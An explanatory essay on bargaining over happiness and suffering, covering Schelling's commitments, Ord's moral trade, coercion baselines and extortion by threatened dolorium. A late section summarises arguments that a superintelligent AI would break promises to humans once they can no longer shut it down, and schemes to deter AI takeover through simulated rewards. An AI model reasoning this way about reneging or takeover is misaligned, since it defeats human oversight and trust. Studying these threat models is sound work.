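# Threats and promises in the production of happiness and suffering

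## What would it mean to trade in happiness and suffering?

A threat or promise in the production of happiness and suffering is a proposal in which one actor makes the creation of happiness or suffering depend on what another actor does. The proposal can influence the other party because that party cares about happiness and suffering, wherever they occur and whoever feels them, and will give something up to get more happiness or less suffering. The proposer need not care about either. Writers on the subject mostly have very powerful actors in mind, such as civilisations spread over many star systems, or superintelligent AI systems (systems that outdo people at nearly every mental task). They mostly use game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, along with some ethics.

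In *An Essay on Bargaining*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1956) imagined a man who knocks at a door and says that he will stab himself on the porch unless he gets $10. The householder would lose nothing of her own by refusing, so if she pays, it is because she does not want a stranger to bleed. An ordinary extortionist has to be able to reach the victim or something she owns, but this man needs only her concern and her knowledge of what he will do. If he had the resources of a galaxy, and her concern did not weaken with distance, he could threaten to create suffering anywhere, in beings he made for the purpose. The same concern would make her willing to pay anyone able to create happiness.

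### Hedonium and dolorium

Hedonium is matter arranged to produce as much happiness as possible per unit of energy, and dolorium is the equivalent for suffering. Carl Shulman coined both words, from "hedonistic" and "dolorous", in his 2012 blog post *Are pain and pleasure equally energy-efficient?* The philosopher Nick Bostrom used "hedonium" in *Superintelligence* (2014). Some writers say "utilitronium" instead, but according to the EA Forum's *Hedonium* entry, that word can also cover whatever else a moral theory counts as valuable, such as satisfied preferences.

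Shulman noted that the Sun puts out many orders of magnitude more energy than life on Earth uses, and that animal nervous systems use only part of what life uses. Very efficient computers could emulate those nervous systems in software with much less energy. A designer who wanted only pleasure, or only pain, could then reduce conscious software to the features that produce it. This assumes that software can feel something, which remains disputed in the philosophy of mind. If it can, and we add up pleasure and subtract pain, then human and animal life would barely affect the total in a civilisation that settled the galaxy and devoted even a modest share of its resources to hedonium or dolorium. Shulman's default guess was that hedonium produces as much pleasure per joule as dolorium produces pain, although Knutsson (2017), in a reply, doubted that pleasure and pain come in units that allow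 this comparison.

Bargaining came up only in the comments under the post. One reader argued that open competition between spacefaring cultures would leave little hedonium or dolorium, since matter used for bliss does not help its owner to spread. The same reader thought that the two become more or less likely together, because rivals have a reason to threaten dolorium to extort resources from powerful factions that want hedonium, but neither is of much use to anyone if nobody powerful cares. Another comment asked whether threats of "supertorture" would be more common than promises of extreme pleasure, but nobody in the thread answered.

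*Convergence and Compromise* (Forethought, 2025) sets out an argument that some actors with resources on that scale would care enough to pay. Most of what people want for themselves has diminishing returns, so a tenth house adds less than the first. Returns on what they want for the world tend to diminish more slowly, and sometimes never do. As wealth grows, spending should therefore shift towards the wants that remain unsatisfied, and an extremely rich actor might spend nearly everything on those. Values are called linear if twice the resources always achieve twice the good.

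Forethought accepts the argument only in part. Linear values need not be kind, since someone might want more and more shrines to their own image. Today's very rich also don't behave as the simple version of the argument would predict. Forethought estimates that billionaires own about $16 trillion, which would earn $800 billion a year at a 5 per cent return, and that they give away about $50 billion a year, or some 6 per cent of that income. This is weak evidence about actors millions of times richer, but it counts against assuming that wealth makes people altruistic. In any case, bargaining over happiness and suffering needs only one party who cares about them and another who has resources, and the second may well be selfish.

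### Moral trade

*Moral Trade* (Ord 2015) sets out a theory of the friendly version of such bargaining. Ord defines moral trade as trade "that is made possible by differences in the parties' moral views". In his main example, Victoria and Paul are friends. Victoria is a vegetarian who cares above all about the suffering of farm animals. Paul gives a tenth of his income to fight poverty and thinks that animals do not matter morally. Without either changing the other's mind, they agree that he will stop eating meat and she will give 1 per cent of her income to the world's poor. Paul gives up a minor convenience and gets several hundred dollars a year for a cause he believes in, while Victoria roughly doubles her effect on animal suffering at a modest cost.

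Both sides can gain from a moral trade because they disagree about what matters. Pelc (2025), in *Who's Afraid of Moral Trade?*, compares it to trade in goods, where differences in taste leave both sides better off after a swap. Even direct opponents can find something to exchange. In another of Ord's examples, a defender of gun rights and a supporter of gun control each plan to give $1,000 to campaigns that would cancel out, so they agree to send the $2,000 to Oxfam, which both admire. Forethought applies the same idea to the division of galaxies. Suppose most people want a good future of a familiar kind, and a minority wants the greatest possible total of welfare. The majority could take the Milky Way and the minority all the other galaxies within reach, and each side would get nearly everything it wanted.

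In the strict sense, a moral trade is an exchange that makes the world better according to both parties' differing moral views. Ord calls this "pure" moral trade, and calls a trade "mixed" when one side's gain is only personal, as when Victoria pays a stranger to give up meat. A bargain between someone who cares about happiness everywhere and someone who wants shrines would usually be mixed, unless the shrine-builder sees building them as a duty.

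Ord's analysis depends on a default option, meaning what the parties would do if they did not trade. He plots each possible arrangement on a graph whose two axes show how good each party judges it to be. A deal can attract both parties only if it lies above and to the right of the default. The parties therefore have to know what would have happened otherwise to know whether they have gained, and Ord regards this as one of the serious obstacles to moral trade. Victoria needs factual trust, the confidence that Paul has stopped eating meat. She also needs what Ord calls counterfactual trust, the confidence that he would not have stopped anyway. Receipts and penalties help with factual trust, but contract law does not help with counterfactual trust, and Paul himself may not know whether he would have stopped without the deal.

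### Ada and Ben

Suppose Ada and Ben each control 100 units of resources. Ada wants monuments and scores one point for every unit of resources she keeps for them. She is indifferent to happiness and suffering. Ben scores one point for every unit of happiness and loses *w* points for every unit of suffering, whoever makes them. Unless stated otherwise, *w* is 1, so one unit of suffering cancels one unit of happiness for Ben. Someone who gives priority to preventing suffering would have a higher *w*. At *w* = 5, Ben would lose 50 points for ten units of suffering. One unit of resources makes one unit of happiness or one unit of suffering. Ada and Ben can give each other resources without loss, and neither can seize what the other holds.

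Without a deal, Ada puts her 100 units into monuments and scores 100. Ben turns his 100 units into happiness and also scores 100. Nobody makes any suffering, because nobody wants it. Any suffering in the basic example therefore comes from bargaining.

Now suppose Ada tells Ben that she will turn 10 of her units into suffering unless he gives her 4 of his. If he agrees, he has 96 units left for happiness and scores 96, while Ada scores 104. If he refuses and she carries out the threat, she has 90 units left for monuments and scores 90, and the suffering lowers Ben's score from 100 to 90. Ben would rather have 96 than 90, so he seems to have a reason to agree. But once he has refused, Ada would do better to spend all 100 of her units on monuments and score 100, and Ben can work that out too.

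### Commitment and credibility

Schelling's essay addresses Ada's difficulty. He argued that a bargainer can gain by giving up freedom of choice. Suppose a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer, and the seller knows it. The buyer can say that he won't pay more than $16,000, but the seller has no reason to believe him. So the buyer makes a binding, public bet with a third party that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Any higher price would now cost him over $21,000 in total, more than the house is worth to him. His claim that he won't pay more is now true, and the seller can either accept $16,000 or keep the house.

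A commitment is a step that binds an actor to do later what it would then rather not do. Credibility is the other party's belief that the actor will do it. An actor can have one without the other. A good bluffer, for example, is believed without being bound. If Ada bound herself to a threat but failed to make this known, Ben would refuse, she would have to carry out the threat, and both would fall to 90. Schelling called commitment a needless surrender of flexibility unless the other side can plainly see it. He also described two bargainers who deal by post and each sign a final offer before the other's letter arrives, leaving both bound to incompatible positions.

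The essay became the second chapter of Schelling's book *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), which spread the idea to the study of deterrence and arms control. More than thirty years later, in *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, Schelling recalled seeing it "evidenced continually in practice" while he worked on foreign aid negotiations in Europe and Washington. In lecture notes from 2014, the political scientist Branislav Slantchev groups the ways of gaining credibility into three kinds: reducing one's own freedom of action, changing one's future payoffs, and manipulating risk. He also disproves the common belief that a threat can be credible only if carrying it out would hurt the target more than the threatener. Carrying out Ada's threat would hurt her exactly as much as Ben, but that alone does not make the threat empty.

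Promises need commitment too. If Ben pays Ada in advance to produce happiness, she will be tempted to keep the payment and build another monument. Ord suggests remedies from ordinary commerce, such as having each side put money in escrow and lose it if they break the deal. Forethought expects that superintelligent systems could make contracts iron-clad, so that traders would not have to trust each other. But a device that can bind Ada to deliver happiness could presumably also bind her to deliver suffering, so better contracts would not by themselves favour promises over threats.

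One can also imagine trade between parties who never meet or communicate. Each predicts what the other would do, and keeps its side of the bargain because it expects the other to do the same. Philosophers call this acausal trade because neither party's action causes the other's.

### Threats, promises and the baseline

Slantchev's notes define a threat as a pledge to impose costs on an opponent who acts against one's wishes, and a promise as a pledge to provide benefits to an opponent who complies. Costs and benefits must be measured against something, which work on coercion calls the baseline. The most useful baseline for studying incentives is what would have happened without the proposal. A threat is then a commitment to make the other party worse off than the baseline unless it complies, and a promise is a commitment to make it better off if it complies.

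The same words can express a threat or an offer. "Your money or your life" is robbery in a back alley, but, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion* points out, a pharmaceutical company could put the same choice to a patient, and it might be an offer that saves the patient's life. The entry describes a simple test, which compares the outcome the recipient likes less with the baseline. Someone who refuses a robber gets hurt, and people who keep their valuables normally don't, so the robber is making a threat. A travel agent is making an offer, because a customer who declines gets no holiday, which is how things stood before. Philosophers call proposals that combine the two "throffers" ("pay and I will make happiness, refuse and I will make suffering"). By this test they count as threats, because refusal leaves the recipient below the baseline.

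Ada might say "I will stop making suffering if you pay me 4 units" in two different situations. In the first, which slightly changes the basic example, her usual building method creates 10 units of suffering as a by-product, and a clean method would cost her 2 units more. She did not choose the usual method with Ben in mind. In the second, she builds cleanly, as in the basic example, and would start making suffering only to get money from him.

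| Ada's situation | No proposal | Ben pays 4 | Ben refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suffering is a by-product of her building | Ada 100, Ben 90 | Ada 102, Ben 96 | Ada 100, Ben 90 |
| Suffering is made only to extract payment | Ada 100, Ben 100 | Ada 104, Ben 96 | Ada 90, Ben 90 |

In both rows, Ben ends up with 96 if he pays and 90 if he refuses, but he starts from a different baseline. In the by-product case, the payment lifts him from 90 to 96 and Ada from 100 to 102, so Ada has made a promise and both gain from it. In the extraction case, the payment takes him down from 100 to 96, so Ada has made a threat. The rows also differ in what Ada loses if Ben refuses. In the by-product case, she carries on as before and loses nothing, so Ben can easily believe that the suffering will continue. In the extraction case, she has to spend 10 units on something she does not want.

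The baseline also explains why a threat need not involve suffering. Suppose Ada has been making happiness for her own reasons and would continue to do so, but tells Ben she will stop unless he pays. She is making a threat, even though she proposes only to do less good. The philosopher Robert Nozick, whose article "Coercion" (1969) opened the modern debate, had a comparable case, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Coercion*, in which a drug dealer tells a regular, addicted customer that he will stop selling to him unless the customer carries out an assault. But if Ada had already lost interest in making happiness, her request for payment to continue would be an offer. How things used to be does not settle whether a proposal is a threat or an offer. The ethics handout *Coercion* (2026) explains that Harry Frankfurt made this objection to Nozick with the case of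 a merchant who raises his prices. His customers are worse off than before, but he has only made them a poorer offer.

Nozick took the baseline to be the "normal or natural or expected course of events", a phrase he recognized as ambiguous. In his best-known case, a slave owner who regularly beats a slave proposes one day to skip the beating if the slave performs some task. The proposal is an offer if the baseline is what the slave can predict, since he would otherwise be beaten, but a threat if the baseline is what ought to happen, since nobody should beat him at all. When the two baselines differ, Nozick used the one the recipient would prefer. The slave would prefer the moral baseline, so the owner is threatening him.

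Other philosophers have modified this answer in different ways. Michael Gorr would let the recipient's preferences govern in every case. But people can prefer almost anything. Customers would prefer free electricity, and by that standard a company that cuts off non-payers is threatening them. Ben would likewise prefer Ada to spend all 100 of her units on happiness and get nothing in return, and on Gorr's view that preference alone could make her demand for something in return a threat. On Alan Wertheimer's more widely used account, a proposal is a threat if the proposer would leave the recipient worse off than the recipient ought to be. This test often works well between people who share a legal system. It is much harder to apply between Ada and Ben, because he thinks that nobody may create suffering and she sees nothing wrong with it. They would have to settle that disagreement before they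 could use a moral baseline.

The predictive baseline is therefore better for working out what each party will do, since Ada and Ben can agree on a forecast without agreeing on ethics. It does give cold verdicts, classing the slave owner's proposal as a promise, and Ada's in the by-product case too, even if Ben finds her building methods monstrous. Calling a proposal a promise in this sense does not mean approving of it, and any norm against threats would still need a dividing line that people with different morals could accept. Nozick's full definition of coercion is less useful here because it requires the target to give in. It therefore excludes threats that the target refuses, and those are the ones after which somebody may actually create the suffering.

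Another approach compares the outcome with a world without the proposer. Forethought uses it in an example where Alice threatens to mistreat large numbers of animals unless Bob, who cares about them, hands over resources. Whatever Bob does, he is likely to see the world as worse than if Alice "had never been in the picture". The comparison captures his grievance well, but it doesn't distinguish between cases that a theory of bargaining has to treat differently. Without Ada, Ben would score 100. With her by-product deal he scores 96, even though the deal itself gains him 6 points. His complaint is about Ada's building, since her proposal has only made things better for him.

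The predictive baseline has its own weakness, because the proposer can tamper with it. Ord mentions a person who thinks animals have no moral value and starts eating meat in the hope that somebody will pay him to stop. In David Zimmerman's example, from the debate on coercion, an employer offers a destitute man on an island a pittance for his work, while preventing anyone from building the boats in which the man could leave. In both cases the recipient gains compared with his situation just before the offer, but the proposer has arranged that situation. Ada could do the same by switching to a method that creates suffering, at no benefit to her building, a year before she approaches Ben. If the baseline excludes only what she says to Ben, it is 90 and she is making a promise, but if it also excludes her expectation of payment, it is 100 and she is making a threat. The second reading is sounder,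 because the suffering would not exist without the prospect of a sale.

Ben, however, cannot observe what Ada would have done otherwise. He sees only 10 units of suffering and a price, so he cannot tell the by-product case from the staged one. This is Ord's problem of counterfactual trust again, but here Ada gains by exploiting it. Ord did not think such incentives would make moral trade harmful on balance, since people would stop making offers if they came to believe that their offers made things worse. That may hold for a group of buyers who can watch the overall results and agree to stop, but it is less reassuring for Ben alone. Once the suffering has begun, paying 4 units to end 10 looks worthwhile to him each time, even if Ada began it because he was ready to pay.

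## When would promises of happiness be made, and when would they become a race?

Ada's by-product deal worked because a clean building method took only 2 of her units and spared Ben 10 units of suffering. A promise to create happiness is harder to agree on. Suppose she offers to turn 10 of her units into happiness in return for a payment of *t*. She gives up 10 units of monuments and receives *t*, so she gains *t* − 10. Ben gets 10 units of happiness but gives up *t* units that he would have turned into happiness himself, so he gains 10 − *t*. If *t* is 10, neither gains anything, and at any other payment one of them loses and will refuse.

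Now suppose that Ada makes 1.5 units of happiness from each unit of resources, while Ben still makes 1. Her 10 units of resources yield 15 units of happiness, so Ben gains 15 − *t*, and any price *t* between 10 and 15 leaves both better off. At a price of 12, Ada ends with 102 points and Ben with 103. Pelc's general condition is that a moral trade is possible as long as the party making a commitment gives up less than the commitment is worth to the other party. Threats don't have to meet this condition, because a threatener who gets her way never has to spend resources on the harm.

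The price also determines how much happiness the deal adds to the world. At a price of 10, total happiness increases by 5 units and the total for monuments stays the same. At 15, the total for monuments increases by 5 units and happiness stays the same, because Ben gives up as much happiness as he buys.

### Where the gains could come from

Ada's advantage in the example is skill. She might have a better design for conscious software, or better computers to run it on. People already buy this kind of skill when they give to charity. Ord points out that a donor in effect pays the charity's staff to do good that the donor would do less efficiently. But a trade based on know-how may not last, because Ben could buy Ada's design once and then produce happiness himself at her rate. Differences in technique might also shrink, just as Forethought expects superintelligent advice to bring investors'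 forecasts closer together and so remove one of today's reasons for trading.

Location could matter for longer. Some groups may care far more about resources in our solar system than about distant galaxies, while others don't mind where resources are. Suppose half of Ada's 100 units lie in a distant galaxy, where a monument is worth only a fifth of a point to her. Without a deal she scores 60. If she filled the distant half with happiness, she would lose 10 points and Ben would gain 50. If he gives her 20 nearby units in return, she ends with 70 and he ends with 130. Both gain, even though neither is better at making anything, because Ada owns distant resources that she hardly values and Ben values more.

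Deals like this already exist. In 1987 the charity Conservation International bought $650,000 of Bolivian debt at a discount, and in return Bolivia set up protected areas in the Amazon. Pelc counts more than 140 such swaps since then. Norway, through the Amazon Fund, helps compensate Brazilian farmers who leave the forest standing. Norway can't grow a similar rainforest itself at a reasonable price, and it values the standing forest more than the farmers would value the cleared land.

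Forethought also lists differences in patience and in attitudes to risk. If Ada wants her monuments soon and Ben doesn't mind when happiness occurs, he can give her resources now in return for a larger amount of happiness later. They can also trade over risks that nobody can remove. For example, even a very advanced society might not know whether aliens had already settled a distant galaxy. If a claim to that galaxy has an even chance of yielding 100 units or nothing, it is worth 50 units to Ben, but an owner whose returns diminish quickly might sell it to him for 30.

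The remaining possibility is a good that satisfies two views at once, which Forethought calls a hybrid good. People who care only about bliss and people who care mostly about wisdom could build one society whose members are both blissful and wise. Ada and Ben might build monuments out of material that feels happy. If each unit gave each of them 0.9 points, they could pool their 200 units and score 180 apiece. If it gave each of them only 0.4, they would score 80 apiece and do better by using their resources separately. A hybrid is worth building only if the points each unit gives the two of them add up to more than 1, because they can always split the resources instead.

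### Why linear values leave little room

Most of these opportunities for trade depend on someone caring less about the next unit of something. For little in return, someone with diminishing returns will give up their last galaxy, someone impatient will give up the far future, and someone cautious will give up a gamble. These opportunities disappear if both sides have linear values and don't discount the future. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* therefore considers large mutual gains especially unlikely between such views. Hybrid goods could still provide some gains, but each view probably has a very specific best use for a unit of resources, and a structure that produces the most happiness per joule is unlikely to also make a good monument.

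People whose views look alike may have the least to gain from trading with each other. Forethought imagines that Annie and Bob both care about worship but have different gods, while Claudia cares about the environment. No single act counts as worship of both gods, so Annie and Bob have little to offer each other, and either of them would probably gain more by trading with Claudia.

Indifference to happiness makes it easy to promise only where producing it doesn't compete for resources the actor wants for something else. Pelc argues that if everyone had one pet issue and was indifferent to all the others, frictionless trade could achieve as much welfare as complete moral agreement. But his traders can give each other what they want without giving up much, as when a vegetarian who is indifferent to software agrees to use only the open-source kind. Ada is indifferent to happiness too, yet making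 it uses up matter and energy that she wants for monuments. The best prospects are therefore small changes to what an actor is already doing. Forethought gives the example of digital beings, whose welfare most people might care little about but could easily improve, so the minority who do care could pay them to.

Timing also matters. Forethought observes that people who bargain before they are rich may be content with goods they soon have enough of, whereas the very rich may have only linear wants left. In *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026), Forethought expects trade itself to shift resources toward people with linear values. People with diminishing returns would be reluctant to exchange safe resources near Earth for distant ones that might turn out to be occupied, and would end up trading most of what they have to those with linear values. The buyers would then own nearly everything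 and have much less reason to trade with one another.

Where trade adds little, the outcome depends mainly on what each side owned to begin with. *Convergence and Compromise* makes a rough guess at these starting shares. If one person in *N* is altruistic, altruists might make up about ten in *N* of the people with roughly linear values of any kind, because such values are rare today and altruists are unusually likely to hold them. The guess has very little evidence behind it, and Forethought itself gives reasons why great wealth and long reflection might make linear values common among everyone else.

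### Racing to sell happiness

If actors can gain by promising to produce happiness, several may want to do so. They might then compete to produce happiness in order to win payment or favour from those who value it, which could be called a "hedonium race", though the term is not established. They may bid against each other for an order, or produce the happiness first and hope for a reward.

Suppose first that Ada bids against a rival, Cora, who also makes 1.5 units of happiness per unit of resources and also wants monuments. Ada offers Ben 15 units of happiness for 14 units of resources. Cora offers the same for 13, Ada replies with 12, and they continue until the price is just above 10, below which they would sell at a loss. This is Bertrand competition, the textbook model of price competition. Ben gets nearly the whole gain of 5, and the suppliers get almost nothing. At that price, all 100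 units of his resources would buy about 150 units of happiness.

The result is less generous if the rivals are unequal. If Cora made only 1.2 units of happiness per unit of resources, she would need 12.5 units of resources to make 15 units of happiness, and Ada could win the order by asking for slightly less than that. Ada and Cora might also agree not to undercut each other, which would be easier if they expected to meet repeatedly. Competition also gives them a reason to lower quality. According to Forethought, even two people who accept classical utilitarianism might disagree about what pleasure is and which physical structures produce it most efficiently. A supplier under pressure will make whatever passes Ben's test with the fewest resources. If his test is wrong, the race could fill galaxies with something that only resembles happiness.

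A race to produce first works differently. Suppose Ben announces that he will give 10 units of resources to either Ada or Cora, whichever has made more happiness by a certain date. Neither can recover what she has spent, so economists would call this an all-pay contest. No fixed amount is safe to spend, because if Cora expects Ada to spend 4, she will spend slightly more, and Ada, expecting that, will spend more still. Once their spending nears 10, one of them does better to stay out, and then the other has no need to spend so much.

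In equilibrium, each chooses her spending at random, with every amount between 0 and 10 equally likely. If Cora does this, Ada wins with probability *x*/10 when she spends *x*. Her expected prize is 10 × *x*/10 = *x*, which equals what she spent, so no amount does better than any other. Each spends 5 on average, and expected total spending is 10, the full value of the prize. Adding more equal competitors doesn't change that total, although each spends less on average.

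At 1.5 units of happiness per unit spent, Ben can expect 15 units of happiness for his prize of 10. On average he does as well as he would from bidding, and the suppliers again make nothing. But the risk is very different, because total production in any one contest might be close to zero or close to 30, and the losing supplier ends up with less than she started with unless she spent nothing. If the suppliers made happiness no more efficiently than Ben does, he would only break even on average. He would do much better if he gave up nothing by awarding the prize, as with a place in an alliance he was going to form anyway.

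Competitors race less hard when the prize is worth more to one than to the other. If it were worth 10 to Ada but only 5 to Cora, Cora would never spend more than 5 and would stay out half the time. Ada would not need to spend more than 5 either, and expected total spending would fall to 3.75.

In a race to supply happiness, even the losers' spending produces happiness, whereas in an arms race each side's spending cancels the other's and both end up poorer. Anyone who values happiness therefore gains from the race to supply it, even if they didn't offer the prize. The suppliers have a reason to stop it, and someone like Ben with a high *w* might also regret it if the same prize could have paid for preventing suffering.

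Ben, though, has a reason to withhold the prize after a race to produce happiness. He already has the happiness he wanted, and he could use each unit of the prize to produce more. Suppliers will race only if they believe he will hand over the prize anyway.

### Waiting for someone else to buy

A second buyer may drive the first one out of a market for happiness, rather than driving up the price as in a market for houses. Ben values happiness whoever pays for it, so if Dan buys 15 units from Ada, Ben benefits without paying.

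Suppose ten buyers each think a unit of happiness is worth a tenth of a unit of resources. Ada's 15 units are worth 1.5 to each buyer and 15 to all of them together, and would cost her 10 to make. No buyer would pay 10 alone. If each paid 1.2, Ada would get 12 and everyone would gain. But nine payments come to 10.8, which is still enough for her, so the tenth buyer would rather keep his 1.2 and enjoy the happiness anyway. Each of the others can reason the same way. Economists call this the free-rider problem, and it affects public goods, which are goods whose benefits nobody can be excluded from. Forethought uses Paul Christiano's term "moral public goods" for things that many people want to exist for moral reasons, and traces the idea back to the economist Milton Friedman.

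In Forethought's main example, a million people each own a distant galaxy. Each owner can use their galaxy to run simulations of themselves, or to make something everybody values, such as hedonium or civilisations of flourishing people. All the owners have linear values. Each values simulations of themselves a thousand times as much as the shared good and places no value on simulations of anyone else.

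If a galaxy full of an owner's own simulations is worth 1 point to him, a galaxy of the shared good is worth 0.001 points. Acting alone, each owner chooses simulations and scores 1. If all of them switch, each gets a million galaxies of the shared good, worth 1,000 points. But an owner who stays out while the rest switch scores 1,000.999, with 999.999 from their galaxies and 1 from his own. Staying out gains him 0.999 points whatever the others do, so if everyone reasons this way, they each score 1.

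The example makes deals look more promising for parties with linear values. A hybrid good shared by two parties can at most double what each gets, and a hundredfold gain would need something nearly ideal by a hundred different standards at once. The galaxy owners gain a thousandfold because they need only one thing that all of them value a little. But a deal among fewer than a thousand owners would give each less than 1 point, which is worse than no deal.

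Forethought's preferred remedy is taxation. In a second example, 10 billion people have $10,000 each, or $100 trillion in total. They care most about basic comforts, with diminishing returns, then about simulations of themselves, and very slightly about the shared good. Without coordination, each spends $400 on comforts and $9,600 on simulations. If they can bind one another to contribute, a dollar from each person puts $10 billion into the shared good, so each spends $100 on comforts and $9,900 on it. A single ruler with the same tastes who owned everything would spend nothing on the shared good. Forethought therefore favours spreading power widely but keeping governments that can tax, though it admits that taxation also takes money from people who don't value what it buys.

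Forethought is less hopeful about social norms, since social pressure probably works best in communities of hundreds or thousands, which may not include everyone who needs to take part. It at first found voluntary contracts more promising. In an assurance contract, everyone who signs agrees to pay if enough others sign. A contract that needs every signature fails if one person refuses, but if it needs only 90 per cent, each person may hope to be among the 10 per cent who don't have to sign. Forethought modelled such a contract among 1,000 people who each valued the shared good 1 per cent as much as their own simulations, and found that it would take effect about a third of the time. With 100 million people who valued the shared good only 0.001 per cent as much, it would almost never take effect, although each signatory would pay $1 for a result worth $900 to them.

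Better technology might make things worse by letting someone who expected such a contract alter their own mind to stop caring about the shared good. The organiser would then leave them out, and their former self would get the good without contributing. The organiser could promise in advance to include everyone who had ever cared about the good, but then organisers and free riders would compete to commit first.

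Forethought's remaining remedy, evidential cooperation in large worlds, needs no contract. The idea is that a big enough universe or multiverse contains many agents who reason much as we do, and that our choices are evidence about theirs. An owner who picks simulations of himself should then expect those agents to pick simulations of themselves, which are worthless to him. If he picks the shared good, he should expect them to make it too, and he values it wherever it is. Free-riding would be evidence that the others were free-riding too, so even a world dictator would have a reason to contribute. But the argument will persuade only people who accept that they should act on such evidence and who think the correlation is strong enough, and both points are disputed.

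Another reason for doubt is that, as Forethought notes, people who learn that some charity does a huge amount of good per dollar rarely change how they split their money between themselves and others. If people set aside a fixed share for moral purposes, neither cheaper happiness nor coordination will increase that share. A group may also agree to promote something bad that its members consider good, such as excessive punishment of wrongdoers. And a group that can act together for something all its members value may be easier to threaten with something they all hate.

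### Believing a promise to pay later

Many of these deals involve a delay, so one side has to trust the other to deliver later. Ben gives Ada resources now in return for happiness in the far future, or suppliers make happiness now for a prize later. When Pelc surveyed about 4,300 Americans on moral trades over party politics and abortion, majorities were open to them, but credibility was the main practical worry, especially among people with strong views. Those respondents were judging other humans, and credibility may be harder to establish when the parties aren't human.

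Splitting a deal into instalments can help. Suppose Ben pays Ada 12 units for 15 units of happiness in ten equal parts, each paid in advance. For each part, she receives 1.2 units and spends 1 on making happiness. Cheating once would save her 1 unit but lose her the 0.2 profit on every later part, so she gains from being honest only while more than five later parts remain. If Ben knows when the deal ends, he will refuse to pay for the last few parts, which brings the end forward and gives Ada a reason to cheat sooner. An open-ended relationship avoids this problem.

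Thompson (2025) applies similar reasoning to humans facing a superintelligence that wants wealth. Using a simple economic model, he argues that if people can withhold their future output, even a system with no long-term stake in them has an incentive to trade on credit rather than steal. Competition between several such systems would also restrain them if people could flee from one to another. The argument holds only if the weaker party continues to have something that the stronger one wants and can't more easily make for itself.

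*AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, an essay on the website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, considers a case where that condition fails. Humans who could still shut down a young AI system offer to let it grow into a superintelligence if it will later devote a significant fraction of the universe's resources to a future humans would find wonderful. Once it has grown, they can't punish it and it no longer needs them. The essay compares this to treaties that European colonists made with Native Americans and broke when the tribes could no longer resist, though it adds that colonists mostly kept some treaties.

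On this view, a binding commitment would work only if humans could also recognise it. The essay imagines a buyer to whom a working car is worth $10,000 and a broken one nothing, and a salesman who asks $8,000. If the proportion of working cars were fixed, the buyer could take the gamble whenever that proportion was above 80 per cent. But a clever salesman can tell whether a buyer knows about cars, and he shows the working ones to mechanics and the broken ones to everyone else. Likewise, an AI system has a reason to keep its promise only if humans would have refused to release a system that was going to break it. Humans would need to understand the system's mind well enough to tell the difference, and the essay holds that nobody does.

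Minds that can read each other are better placed to trust each other's promises. In 2014, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky and Soares work, designed programs that could inspect each other's code before choosing whether to cooperate. One program, FairBot, cooperates if and only if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it. They proved that any two versions of FairBot cooperate, even if their code differs. So two advanced civilisations might be able to rely on each other's promises of happiness, while anyone much simpler could not rely on either of them.

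Matolcsi (2024), in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, tries to solve the problem by having humans provide the reward later. In some possible courses of history, humans build AI safely and come to control vast resources. They could then simulate AI systems that are about to take over, and give those that leave humanity a planet, say, ten planets to use as they like. An AI system unsure whether it was in a simulation might find it worthwhile to spare the humans. Soares replied in the comments that the argument depended on whether the survivors had enough resources for the reward, and that simulation added nothing important to it. He argued that those closely related to the humans in danger would nearly all be dead too, and that any wider group of benefactors would have a great many reckless species to rescue. Ryan Greenblatt thought the reward might not need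 to be large, since a hundred-millionth of an AI system's expected resources should be enough to stop it from killing everyone.

Wei Dai doubted that the survivors would keep their promises at all. He said that people today can't bind their successors, any more than a child can bind the adult he will become to spend a fortune on comic books and action figures. Matolcsi answered that an adult probably would keep a solemn childhood promise to spend a hundred-millionth of his money on toys. Dai replied that the adult would hardly miss the money because he has diminishing returns to it, while future utilitarians spending resources on what they ultimately value would feel the loss of every planet.

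## Why might threats be more common than promises?

Dai objected that keeping a promise could require future utilitarians to give up whole planets. A threatener need not make such a sacrifice if the target gives in. Schelling observed in *The Strategy of Conflict* that a promise requires a sacrifice from its maker when it works, whereas a threat does so when it fails. This is the simplest reason to expect more threats than promises, and its importance depends on how often targets give in.

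### Paying for success or for failure

Ada commits herself to turning 10 of her units into suffering unless Ben hands over 5. If he pays, she scores 105 and he scores 95. If he refuses, both score 90. Let *p* be the probability that he pays. Compared with the 100 points she would have had anyway, her expected gain is

5*p* − 10(1 − *p*) = 15*p* − 10,

which is positive when *p* is above 2/3. In the basic example no promise of happiness could profit both of them, so if Ada is fairly sure that Ben will give in, a threat can pay where a promise can't.

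More generally, if she threatens *s* units of suffering and demands *d* units of resources, she breaks even when *p* is *s*/(*s* + *d*). Demanding more relative to the threat lowers this probability, but Ben has a reason to give in only if *d* is less than *w* × *s*, the number of points he would lose from the suffering. Her break-even probability is therefore always above 1/(1 + *w*), which is a half when *w* = 1 and a sixth when *w* = 5. With *w* = 5, she could demand 9 units by threatening 2, and she would gain on average if Ben gave in more than about 18 per cent of the time. So it can be worth threatening someone who cares intensely about suffering even if he will probably refuse.

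A promise has the advantage that the person making it loses nothing if it is rejected. When Ada was the better producer and offered Ben 15 units of happiness for 12 units of resources, she would gain 2 if he accepted and lose nothing if he didn't. If he were certain to accept, threatening him would be better for her only if he gave in more than 80 per cent of the time.

*Carrots vs. Sticks* (Dari-Mattiacci and De Geest, 2017) considers a similar calculation for a ruler who can enforce a rule by either rewarding people who comply or punishing those who don't. If rewards and punishments are the same size and take the same resources to apply, and the ruler makes no mistakes about who complied, rewards use fewer resources when fewer than half the people comply, and punishments use fewer when more than half do. The legal economist Donald Wittman proposed this criterion in 1984. It applies to a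 ruler who has already decided to use one or the other, whereas Ada can also leave Ben alone, which takes no resources.

Making a threat larger than necessary also matters less than making a promise larger than necessary, provided the threat works. If Ben complies, Ada has to deliver all the happiness she promised, including the excess, but she doesn't have to inflict any of the suffering she threatened. Schelling's example was someone who wants to frighten another person with tear gas but has only a grenade. Threatening to blow them both up works just as well if the other person complies.

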